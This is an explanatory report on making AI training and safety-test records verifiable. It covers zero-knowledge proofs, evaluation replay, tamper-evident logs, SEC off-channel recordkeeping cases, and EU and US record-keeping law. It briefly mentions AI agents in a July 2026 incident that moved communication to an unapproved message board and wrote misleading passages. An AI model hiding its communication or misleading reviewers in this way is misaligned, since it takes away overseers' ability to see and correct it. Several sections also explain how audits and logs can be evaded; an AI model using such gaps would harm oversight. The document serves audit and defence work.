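A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly while keeping some of the inputs secret. For example, the developer could prove that the model with a particular hash gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's parameters. The guarantee is mathematical, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. Checking a proof takes seconds at most.

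Producing the proof is the difficult part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate number, and because current methods convert the model's calculations into a form of exact whole-number arithmetic that AI chips were not built for.

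One way to reduce the computation required is to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a checkpoint with a published commitment reaches a claimed score on a set of test sequences. According to Xia and colleagues, the amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took. The main operations in one such check took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But the proof covers only the finished model, so a developer that had trained it on forbidden data could still produce one.

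Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to cover a whole training run by proving only samples of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting parameters.
2. During the run, its GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes in a chain. Devices on the cables between the computers separately hash the traffic.
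3. After an auditor has signed the end of the chain, the auditor picks a step and a random selection of numbers within it.
4. The developer repeats that step on its own GPUs and proves that the selected numbers match the published hashes and follow from the published procedure.

The devices on the cables guard against a developer that publishes consistent hashes for a run that never took place. An auditor who selects 4,605 numbers will almost certainly detect an error that affects at least 1% of the results. The auditor never sees the model's design. The developer can also commit in advance to a limit, such as a maximum amount of computation, and each proof then includes a running total.

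An earlier estimate was that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their design to add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1's largest model.

| Source of the extra cost | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making every calculation repeat exactly | 1.6–8.2% |
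| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the parameters from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% |

They expect the proofs to add a further fraction of a percent of overhead. Most of the saving comes from sampling. The proof software also saves work by only checking numbers that the GPUs supply, rather than redoing the training.

These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The largest item comes from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, while Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version on 16,384. The design depends on every calculation giving exactly the same result when the developer repeats it. For one common way of splitting a model across GPUs, existing methods of ensuring this reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%, so the developer would need new software. The cable devices monitor only traffic between computers, not traffic between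 GPUs inside the same computer.

The design covers only the initial training of "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and the mixture-of-experts models that many developers now build. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They consider the riskiest step to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of gradients) for a model with at least a million parameters. Existing systems have proved gradients for larger models, but only after converting the arithmetic, whereas this design must prove the rounded calculations that the GPUs actually performed. If that is impossible, the protocol will need a redesign.

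### Replaying an evaluation

Reviewers can check evaluations much sooner, because running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. They need to confirm that the developer tested the model it released, and then repeat some of the tests.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposes a way to do both. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, observes that the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow. Tang suggests that developers do three things:

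- Publish a hash of each released model as part of its name, and run the model in a way that always gives the same output for the same input.
- Record the official safety tests inside a secure enclave, with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
- Place an identical copy of the model in escrow, meaning with a custodian, and publish it on a schedule fixed in advance. This might be once public models already exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks.

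Someone who uses a model over the internet cannot hash its files, so at first they have only the developer's word that the hash in the model's name is correct. Users could save some of their questions and the model's answers. When the developer publishes the escrowed copy, anyone can check whether its hash matches the one in the model's name and whether it gives the saved answers.

The comparison is much more precise when output is repeatable, because even one changed word then means that the model, the input, the settings or the transcript differs from the record.

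### How many transcripts to rerun

Suppose a developer has logged 1,000 transcripts and falsified 20 of them. A reviewer picks n at random, reruns them, and recognises any false one. The chance of missing all 20 is:

(980/1000) × (979/999) × (978/998) × … , with n fractions

This probability falls as n grows, from 5.09% with 137 transcripts to 4.97% with 138, so the reviewer needs to rerun 138 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The simpler formula from SciCheck, (1 − 0.02)<sup>n</sup>, gives 149 because it allows for picking the same transcript twice.

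| Falsified transcripts among 1,000 | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 57 |
| 20 | 138 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 1 | 950 |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread falsification but can easily miss a single false record. If the developer's safety claim depends on one transcript, such as that of the only attempt at the most dangerous task, the reviewer should choose that one to rerun instead of relying on the sample to include it.

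The developer must commit to all 1,000 transcripts before it learns which ones the reviewer will pick. The calculation also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false transcript. If reruns exposed false transcripts only half the time, the reviewer would need about twice as many.

Long tests of AI agents cost more to repeat, and the websites and programs an agent used may have changed since. The reviewer can instead give the model the recorded tool responses and check that it issues the same commands. This confirms only what the model wrote, so misleading passages like those from the July 2026 incident would pass. To catch them, the reviewer would also need to rerun the commands or check the operating system's record.

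Tang suggests that, until developers can safely publish an escrowed model, they use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model with the published hash produced particular outputs. These proofs are getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a system called Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. That is fast enough for a short answer, but proving a single hacking attempt of 100 million tokens at that speed would take about 22 days.

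## Can any of these techniques show that nothing was left out?

Hashes, witnesses and timestamps can't prove that a log is complete. Rerunning a logged transcript can expose it as false, but a reviewer can't rerun a test that nobody logged.

A developer might run a safety test once, get a pass, and log it. Or the developer might run the test five times, get four failures and then a pass, and log only the pass. The two logs can be identical, with the same hashes, tree head, countersignatures and timestamp. Any check that uses only the log must then give the same result in both cases, so it can't detect that the failures were left out.

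Better cryptography would not show that a log is complete. An inclusion proof starts from an entry, and a consistency proof compares two sets of entries, so a reviewer has nothing to hash for an event that was never logged. Evidence that nothing was left out has to come from outside the log, either from another record of the same events or from someone who was there.

### How an event can go missing

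| What happened | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after entry | The developer logs a failed test and removes the entry a week later | A tree head that witnesses signed before the deletion |
| Omission before entry | An engineer switches the recorder off, runs the test, and switches it on again | A gap in the recorder's output, or another system's record of the run |
| A second system | A team runs the test on machines that have no recorder | Records held by whoever operates those machines, or a person who knows about them |
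| A narrow duty | The developer must log "release evaluations" and calls its failed attempts "development runs" | Nothing in the log, because the rule never required an entry |

Hash chains and Merkle trees deal only with deletion, because it is the only one of the four that changes the log.

When a record never reaches the log, the cause is often an accident, such as a power failure or an overloaded logger. A reviewer who finds such a gap can't easily tell an accident from a cover-up.

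A second system can develop without anyone planning to deceive. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident communicated on an unapproved message board, and employees may do something similar when the official system is slow or inconvenient.

If the duty to keep records is narrow, a log can be legally complete and still leave out most of what a reviewer would want to see. This kind of omission is the hardest to challenge because nobody has to break a rule or tamper with a recorder.

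### Wall Street's missing messages

US finance shows how easily records can bypass an archive. Brokers have to keep their business messages, but for years many of their staff discussed business on personal phones and chat apps. These "off-channel" messages, as regulators call them, never pass through the systems that feed the archive, so the completeness check in Rule 17a-4 doesn't cover them.

In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities became the first firm to pay a penalty in the SEC's campaign, at $125 million. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that from at least January 2018 to November 2020 its employees often used text messages, WhatsApp and personal email for business, and that it preserved none of these messages. Employees did this openly within the firm, and the managing directors and other supervisors responsible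 for enforcing the firm's policy also used their own devices. When SEC staff asked for documents, the firm often did not search employees' phones. It acknowledged that investigators received some evidence late and permanently lost access to other evidence.

The SEC then investigated other firms. Between December 2021 and November 2024 it charged more than 100 of them and obtained more than $2 billion in penalties, according to its annual results (SEC, 2024). Twelve more firms agreed to pay over $63 million in January 2025, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025). The SEC later reported a total of 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, in a statement that appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). There are fewer actions than firms, probably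 because one action can name several firms. These totals exclude penalties from other regulators, such as the futures regulator that settled separately with J.P. Morgan.

The cases are strong evidence that records can go missing on a large scale even when firms have a legal duty to keep them, a compliance department and a working archive. The firms in the January 2025 round admitted they should have kept the messages. The law firm also says the cases had three things in common: the failures were long-running, senior managers were involved, and the firms had poor systems, or none, for checking whether staff obeyed the ban on such messages.

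The cases are weaker evidence about motive. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during the campaign, said that some brokers and firms used these channels for "convenience" and others did not, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025). Because the messages no longer exist, nobody can use them to work out what share of brokers and firms fell into each group.

Missing messages are also easier to discover than missing AI tests. Every message has a sender and a recipient, so a copy may survive on a phone that the firm doesn't control. A failed test in a developer's own data centre may leave only one transcript, which the developer can erase.

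### When nobody agrees what counts as a record

Brokers object that they can't tell which messages they have to keep. Rule 17a-4 covers communications relating to a firm's "business as such", a phrase the rule has used since 1961 without defining it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). The uncertainty mattered little when staff wrote letters and memos, but it matters much more when colleagues exchange hundreds of short messages a day and only some are about business.

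SIFMA, the trade association for the securities industry, also objects to how strictly the SEC applied the rule. In *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices*, it complains of "strict liability", which means a firm is at fault for a missing record however hard the firm tried to keep it. SIFMA describes the violations as technical and says they did not involve misconduct that harmed investors.

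Some of the SEC's own commissioners agreed. In a September 2024 dissent, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda doubted that firms had "an achievable path to compliance" (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). Qatalyst, the firm in that case, had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, has said that such cases used too many resources relative to any harm to investors, and the SEC later reported in a tally of the cases that they identified no direct harm.

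The objection about clarity is stronger than the one about harm. Investigators look for harm in the records, so failing to keep them makes harm harder to find. J.P. Morgan admitted that some evidence was permanently unavailable, so nobody can know what it would have shown. When the SEC announced that case, Gensler pointed to the 2013 foreign exchange scandal, in which traders had used unofficial channels to break the law.

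A court has since considered how vague the rule is. The SEC accuses representatives of the broker Arete Wealth Management of using text messages to conceal their sales of shares in an oil and gas venture that turned out to be a fraud. Arete argued that the phrase "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the recordkeeping charge, and found that messages about soliciting customers, investments, approvals and fundraising were plainly broker-dealer business. The ruling does not decide whether Arete is liable, but it suggests that the duty is clear enough to enforce in central cases, even if its limits are unclear.

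Firms can also keep too much when it is unclear which records they must keep. In SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), 44% of firms said they had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep. Large firms reported storing 28 million messages on a typical weekday. The survey was small and informal, and SIFMA wants the rule changed, but the behaviour makes sense when deleting the wrong message could cost millions of dollars. The extra material makes it harder for an investigator to find what matters.

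The SEC's regulatory agenda of 7 July 2026 lists a proposal to clarify the phrase "business as such", expected in October 2026, though Proskauer (2026) notes that most practitioners put little weight on agenda dates. The proposal might remove the test altogether, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The agenda labels it "deregulatory", which Sidley reads as a sign that the SEC intends to narrow the duty. The SEC does not appear to have published the proposal by early December, so the existing wording still applies.

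Enforcement has slowed. Choe and Patrone report that the SEC has brought no similar group of cases since January 2025, although FINRA fined one broker $750,000 in January 2026. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the earlier penalties improved firms' recordkeeping.

The industry's own proposal would greatly narrow the definition of what brokers must keep. Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025) summarises a letter in which SIFMA asks the SEC to limit brokers' recordkeeping duty to written messages about substantive securities business that are sent to customers or among registered staff. The proposal would exclude whatever employees type into AI tools and whatever the tools reply. It would also create a "safe harbour", so that one missing message would not by itself suggest that a firm's recordkeeping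 programme was unreasonable. Under these rules, a broker could ask an AI tool which shares to recommend, and an archive without that exchange would still count as complete.

Requiring AI developers to log "safety evaluations" would raise the same difficulty. A researcher who tries twenty dangerous requests on a new model one afternoon might call it an evaluation, a demonstration or debugging. A rule that depends on the purpose of a test lets the developer choose the label after seeing the result. A safer rule would depend on something a machine can detect, such as any run of a listed set of tasks on any saved checkpoint. Engineers would then know what to log, and software could log it automatically. The rule would still miss tasks that aren't on the list.

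### Five attempts and one logged pass

Selective recording can make an unreliable model look safe even if every entry in the log is true. Suppose a model passes a safety test half the time, because its answers vary from run to run. A developer that runs the test once has an even chance of a pass. A developer that keeps trying and logs only a pass has a much better one. If p is the chance of passing one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is:

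1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, this is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%.

| Chance of passing one attempt | At least one pass in 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Hidden attempts also remove most of a pass's value as evidence. Suppose a reviewer is trying to tell whether a model is safe and passes 95% of attempts, or unsafe and passes 50%. If the developer made a single attempt, a pass is 1.9 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. If the developer made up to five attempts and logged only a pass, the safe model would almost always pass at least once and the unsafe model would do so 97% of the time, making a logged pass only 1.03 times as likely from the safe model.

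The same thing happens with scores near a limit. In the earlier example, a model that completes 35 or more of 100 hacking tasks triggers extra safeguards. Suppose the model completes 36 on average, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 tasks. The lowest of five scores will be about 31 on average, well below the limit. Registering the limit in advance does not prevent this, because the developer chooses among results without changing the limit.

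Developers may discard bad runs without thinking of it as cheating. An engineer who sees a bad result will look for a reason, and may find a wrong setting or a program that crashed on three tasks. Engineers rarely check good results this way. If the developer has a plausible reason for discarding each bad run, the log ends up nearly the same as if the developer had meant to deceive.

### Numbered entries and empty entries

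A log can at least reveal some gaps. If the test software numbers each run as it starts, and the log contains runs 211 and 213 but not 212, a reviewer can ask what happened to the missing run. This numbering catches entries that disappear between the test machine and the log. A Merkle tree's own positions can't do this, because the tree numbers only the entries it receives.

Numbering does not reveal a missing entry at the end of the sequence, since nobody knows that run 214 should exist. Regular entries called heartbeats help with this. The recorder adds one every minute, even when nothing has happened, to show that it is running and give the latest run number. This produces 43,200 short entries in 30 days, which a modern log can easily handle. If someone switches the recorder off for two hours, 120 entries will be missing, unless the developer invents them before it next sends a tree head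 to witnesses.

These measures take few resources and work well against crashes, faulty connections and careless tampering. They show that a recorder was running, but not that it was connected to everything that mattered. If a team runs a test overnight on machines the recorder isn't connected to, the log will show no activity for that night, even though the recorder worked correctly. A developer that controls the numbering can also leave unlogged runs unnumbered, so that the sequence shows no gap.

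### Logging a test before anyone knows its result

Selective recording depends on seeing the result first. A developer could remove that opportunity by logging each attempt in this order:

1. The test software writes a "start" entry with the run number and the hashes of the checkpoint, the tasks and the settings.
2. Witnesses sign a tree head that covers the entry.
3. The software loads the tasks and runs the test.
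4. It writes an "end" entry with the result, or with the reason the run stopped early.

If a developer logs each attempt when it starts, five attempts leave five start entries, and a reviewer who sees one pass also sees the four failures. This extends timestamping a safety threshold before a test, because it commits the developer to reporting each attempt as well as to the standard for judging it.

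Reviewers need a firm rule for runs that never finish. If they ignore such runs, the developer can watch the early answers, stop any attempt that is going badly and blame a crash. The chance of a clean-looking pass after five attempts is then nearly 97% again. Counting every unfinished run as a failure removes the incentive to do this, but it penalizes honest developers for hardware faults. A reasonable compromise is to accept the crash explanation if the saved part of the transcript and the machine's error log both support it, and to count the run as a failure otherwise.

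Something must also prevent the developer from running the test without a start entry. An outside evaluator could encrypt the tasks and release the key only after seeing witnesses' signatures on the start entry. But once the developer has decrypted the tasks, it can copy them and practise on them in private. To prevent this, the evaluator could supply different tasks each time, or run the test inside a secure enclave so that the developer never sees the tasks.

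Logging the start of a test does more than any other partial remedy to prevent selective recording of that test, provided that someone other than the developer controls access to the test. When a developer writes and runs its own tests, no outsider holds the tasks, so whether the start is logged depends on the developer's discipline. Even when an outsider supplies the tasks, the developer can write similar ones and rehearse on those.

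### Refusing to release an untested model

A customer, cloud service or regulator could refuse a model unless its developer shows an inclusion proof for an evaluation of that exact checkpoint, just as browsers refuse unlogged certificates.

Refusing to release any model without a logged evaluation would catch a developer that skipped testing altogether. But a developer could still meet this requirement by running a test five times and logging only one pass. The requirement could even make selective recording more likely, because a logged failure might now block a release. It should therefore demand a result for every evaluation whose start was logged, not just one good result.

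The refusal would also be harder to enforce than for certificates, because most customers reach a leading AI model over the internet and can't see which files the developer's servers have loaded. Someone with access to those servers would have to check the hash. A rule about release would not cover models that a developer uses internally, perhaps for months, before releasing them.

### Records held by the cloud provider

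When a developer rents computers from a provider, the provider records which account used which machines, and for how long, so that it can send a bill. The developer can't switch this record off, and the provider loses money if it leaves out any use. A reviewer who gets the billing data directly from the provider therefore has a list of activity that the developer didn't write.

The provider's list shows that a job ran but usually not what the job was. Eight machines running for an hour could be a safety test, a training experiment or ordinary customer traffic. The provider could record more, such as the hash of each model its machines load, but the developer would have to give the provider access to files it normally keeps encrypted. Some providers also aren't independent, because they own shares in the developers whose models they host.

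The provider can also record activity only on its own machines. A developer can rent machines from a second company or use its own data centre, much as brokers' staff moved from company email to WhatsApp. If a developer owns all its computers, no outside provider has any record. A provider's records are most useful when the reviewer has a list of every place the developer can run a model.

### Comparing the log with computing time

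A reviewer could also check whether meters show that the developer's chips were busy for longer than the logged jobs required. If they were, the chips did something that isn't in the log. Accountants do a similar check when they compare a company's books with its bank statements.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips continuously for 30 days, using 7.2 million chip-hours. Meters and logs are imperfect, so suppose the reviewer accepts a difference of up to 1% between them. Up to 72,000 chip-hours could then go unexplained, enough for 144 evaluations of 500 chip-hours each.

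| Unlogged activity | Chip-hours | Share of the month's total |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 500 | 0.007% |
| Four hidden attempts at the same evaluation | 2,000 | 0.03% |
| Further training of an existing model on 64 chips for 2 days | 3,072 | 0.04% |
| 144 evaluations | 72,000 | 1% |
| A training run on 2,000 chips for 10 days | 480,000 | 6.7% |
| A training run on 5,000 chips for 20 days | 2,400,000 | 33% |

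The check would easily expose a large training run. To hide the 480,000 chip-hours within the 1% allowance, the developer would have to spread them over almost seven months. But the allowance could hide all the failed attempts in the earlier example, along with a short period of further training that changed how the model behaved. The check could detect a single evaluation in the monthly total only if the meters and the log agreed to within 0.007%.

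The reviewer can catch much more by comparing the records chip by chip and hour by hour. An evaluation that takes 500 chip-hours might use 50 chips for 10 hours. If the log lists those 50 chips as idle that night and the meters show them working at full speed, the discrepancy is obvious, though it would be too small to notice in the month's total. This comparison requires much more detailed records from both sides, and it helps less in a busy data centre, where most chips are rarely idle.

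A developer could also hide the evaluation inside a job it did log. Adding 500 chip-hours to a training job of 500,000 increases the total by 0.1%, which is less than a large run might lose to crashes and restarts. Test questions sent to the servers that answer customers would be even harder to notice. Metering measures how much computation the chips did, so the reviewer needs other evidence to tell what the computation was for.

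The comparison works only if someone other than the developer controls the meters, and only for chips that have them. A complete account of 10,000 metered chips would not reveal another 1,000 unmetered chips in a different building.

### People who know what is missing

An employee who watched a test fail knows about it even if it wasn't recorded. Employees can therefore report omissions that no technical check would detect, including tests on unlisted machines and failures that a manager renamed "development runs".

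The SEC relies heavily on such reports. In fiscal year 2024, it received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid $255 million in awards. It also fined J.P. Morgan $18 million that year for violating the rule that protects people who want to contact the SEC. Companies can disclose their own omissions too. One of the twelve firms in the January 2025 group reported itself and paid $600,000, while the others generally paid between $4 million and $12 million. The firms differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the discount for self-reporting, but it gives firms a reason to disclose omissions before anyone asks about them.

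Employees may not report what they know. At J.P. Morgan, staff and supervisors used unapproved channels openly for nearly three years. People may stay silent when everyone around them does the same thing, or when they don't realise that a record is missing. An AI developer can also limit what any one employee knows. As AI agents take over more of the testing, fewer people may see a failed run.

A tamper-evident log makes a whistleblower's evidence more useful. Suppose an employee gives a reviewer the transcript of a failed test from 3 March. The reviewer asks the developer for the matching entry and its inclusion proof. If the developer can't supply them, it can't backdate an entry, because witnesses have already signed the tree heads from March. The developer could still say the transcript is forged. The reviewer would then look for the run in the cloud provider's billing records, or rerun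 the tasks on the same checkpoint to see whether it fails in the same way.

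## Does any law require AI developers to keep records this way?

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York do not require developers to keep tamper-evident records. AI laws mostly specify what developers must write down or publish, and sometimes how long they must keep it, but they rarely address changes to the records afterward. By contrast, the SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to either lock their electronic records or keep a history of every change.

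### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". High-risk systems include those used in hiring, lending and policing, and safety components of some regulated products. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The requirements are most detailed for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, whose logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

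These logs record a finished system in operation, so a developer could comply without logging any training runs or pre-release tests. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for "at least six months", and only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Neither article mentions alteration of the logs.

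Test records come under Article 18, which requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to a guide by the software vendor Flux Point Studios. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation must include test logs, as well as test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The signatures are useful evidence of authorship, but the company doesn't have to give anyone outside it a copy or a hash.

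All three articles apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex. It also strengthens the AI Office, the EU body that supervises many AI systems built by the developer of their underlying model. During an inspection, the office's officials may copy records and "seal any business premises and books or records". Comparing the records with that copy reveals any later edit, but not edits made before the copy was taken.

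The leading developers' models mostly fall under separate rules for "general-purpose" AI. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to document how they built each model and, for the most capable ones, how they evaluated it. They must keep these documents for ten years and protect them from unintended alterations. This is the clearest reference to integrity in any of these texts, but the word "unintended" covers accidents better than it covers a company deliberately editing its own files.

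A technical standard could supply the missing detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, but developers don't have to follow such standards unless a law or contract requires it. People also disagree about what a log should contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual entries, such as inputs, outputs and errors, are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Serious failures often come from confusion over who was responsible for a decision, which those entries don't record.

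### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that late amendments brought New York's law closer to California's.

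Both laws let developers redact what they publish, and a developer that does so must "retain the unredacted information for five years". New York's law imposes no other duty to retain records. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break that rule if it published a score of 33 when its model had completed 41 tasks. The state's attorney general would need the transcripts to prove it, but neither law requires the developer to keep them.

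New York's legislature first passed a version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The governor signed that bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text drops the duty to keep test records and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

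New York could still restore some of what it removed. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". A duty to file a tree head every week would fit that wording better than a rule about how developers store their files.

Bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists these bills and describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks.

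Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that would add independent audits, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" that they reasonably need. It would also require developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of any report they publish with redactions. The bill doesn't mention tamper-evidence, but an official could detect later changes to a report by comparing it with the unredacted copy.

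However, the bill would let developers stop compliance auditors from copying or keeping material. Without even a hash, an auditor can't check next year that a transcript is the one they read this year. Letting auditors keep hashes would solve this without exposing secrets.

| Text | Records to keep | For how long | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems in use | At least six months | Not mentioned |
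| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation, including test logs | Ten years | No specific safeguard |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Model documentation | Ten years | Protect from unintended alterations |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Redacted information | Five years | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (repealed) | Tests and results, safety protocols | Deployment plus five years | Not mentioned, though developers had to record revisions to protocols |
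| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Audit reports; redacted information | Deployment plus five years; at least five years | Government receives some unredacted copies |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president presented it as a way of working with the AI industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the administration has considered giving the accord legal force.

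The government's AI task force has since met the six companies and given them until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for board reviews.

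News summaries of the accord, such as Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), list internal controls, audits and board oversight but don't mention the integrity of records. The January standards could add it, since internal controls ordinarily cover who may change a test result.

The timing matters because an auditor that receives its first tree head in January can't tell whether anyone edited the entries in November.

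The accord also leaves open how much the auditors can be trusted. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so has an interest in the answer, but a weak auditor would still be a poor choice to keep the hashes.

### Two proposals from before the accord

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such audits. Its lead author works at AVERI, the institute that tested Google's model in a secure enclave. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and relies less on what the company says.

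| Level | Length | Evidence from the company's records | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Limited internal information and written statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed logs with "cryptographic provenance" | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure | Several million dollars a year |

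Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and interview its staff, but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Tamper-evident logging appears only at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues think might be possible by late 2027 with enough investment.

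That is a reasonable place for logging that covers every machine and uses formally verified software, but it is too late for a simple log of approvals and test results. A simple log needs little computing power, and a company can't create one now for a test it ran last year. An AAL-2 auditor checking whether the company cherry-picked its results would benefit from one immediately.

For the highest levels of assurance, the paper also proposes ways to detect missing evidence, including random samples of logs, accounts of computing use and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they weren't allowed to see, as financial auditors sometimes do.

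The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a law, would require developers to keep copies of their safety frameworks for at least five years, certify that they had followed them, and publish a summary of each model's tests. It would not require them to keep the test logs or hire an auditor. Readers could see that a safety framework had changed between versions, but they would have to trust the reported test results.

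The proposal would also give companies 30 days to correct a violation before facing penalties. This makes more sense for a document that a company forgot to publish than for missing records. Nobody can restore a deleted transcript that has no other copy, and a company might use the 30 days to write a replacement. A record-keeping rule could allow late entries if the log showed that they were late.

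### What a record rule would have to settle

An AI rule modelled on 17a-4 would need to list the records developers must keep. These could include data manifests, training settings, checkpoint hashes, the start and end of every listed evaluation, full transcripts, and approvals and waivers. The rule should define evaluations by something software can detect, to avoid a dispute like the one brokers had over "business as such".

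A rule could follow New York's original formula and require developers to keep records for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. A developer that tested a model in 2027, released it in 2028 and withdrew it in 2031 would have to keep the test records until 2036. New York's 2025 text counted a company's own use of its model as deployment, except for development and evaluation, but the amended law counts only making the model available to others. Under the amended definition, the five years would never start for a model that a company used only internally. A rule should therefore count internal use, and set a fixed period for models that nobody uses. It could also let developers delete most checkpoints on a published schedule while keeping their hashes.

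An AI rule could accept any storage system that passes a practical test, rather than list accepted formats as Rule 17a-4 does. For example, an examiner could pick an evaluation transcript at random and give the developer two working days to produce the file, its inclusion proof and a tree head that outsiders signed within an hour of the evaluation. An audit trail that only the developer's administrators control would fail because it would have no outside signatures.

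The rule would also have to specify who besides the developer can produce the records. AI developers would resist outside access more strongly than brokers did, because a stolen model is worth far more than old emails. One compromise is for developers to keep the checkpoints themselves but store encrypted copies of transcripts and approvals with an outside custodian, with the key split between the custodian and the regulator so that neither can read them alone.

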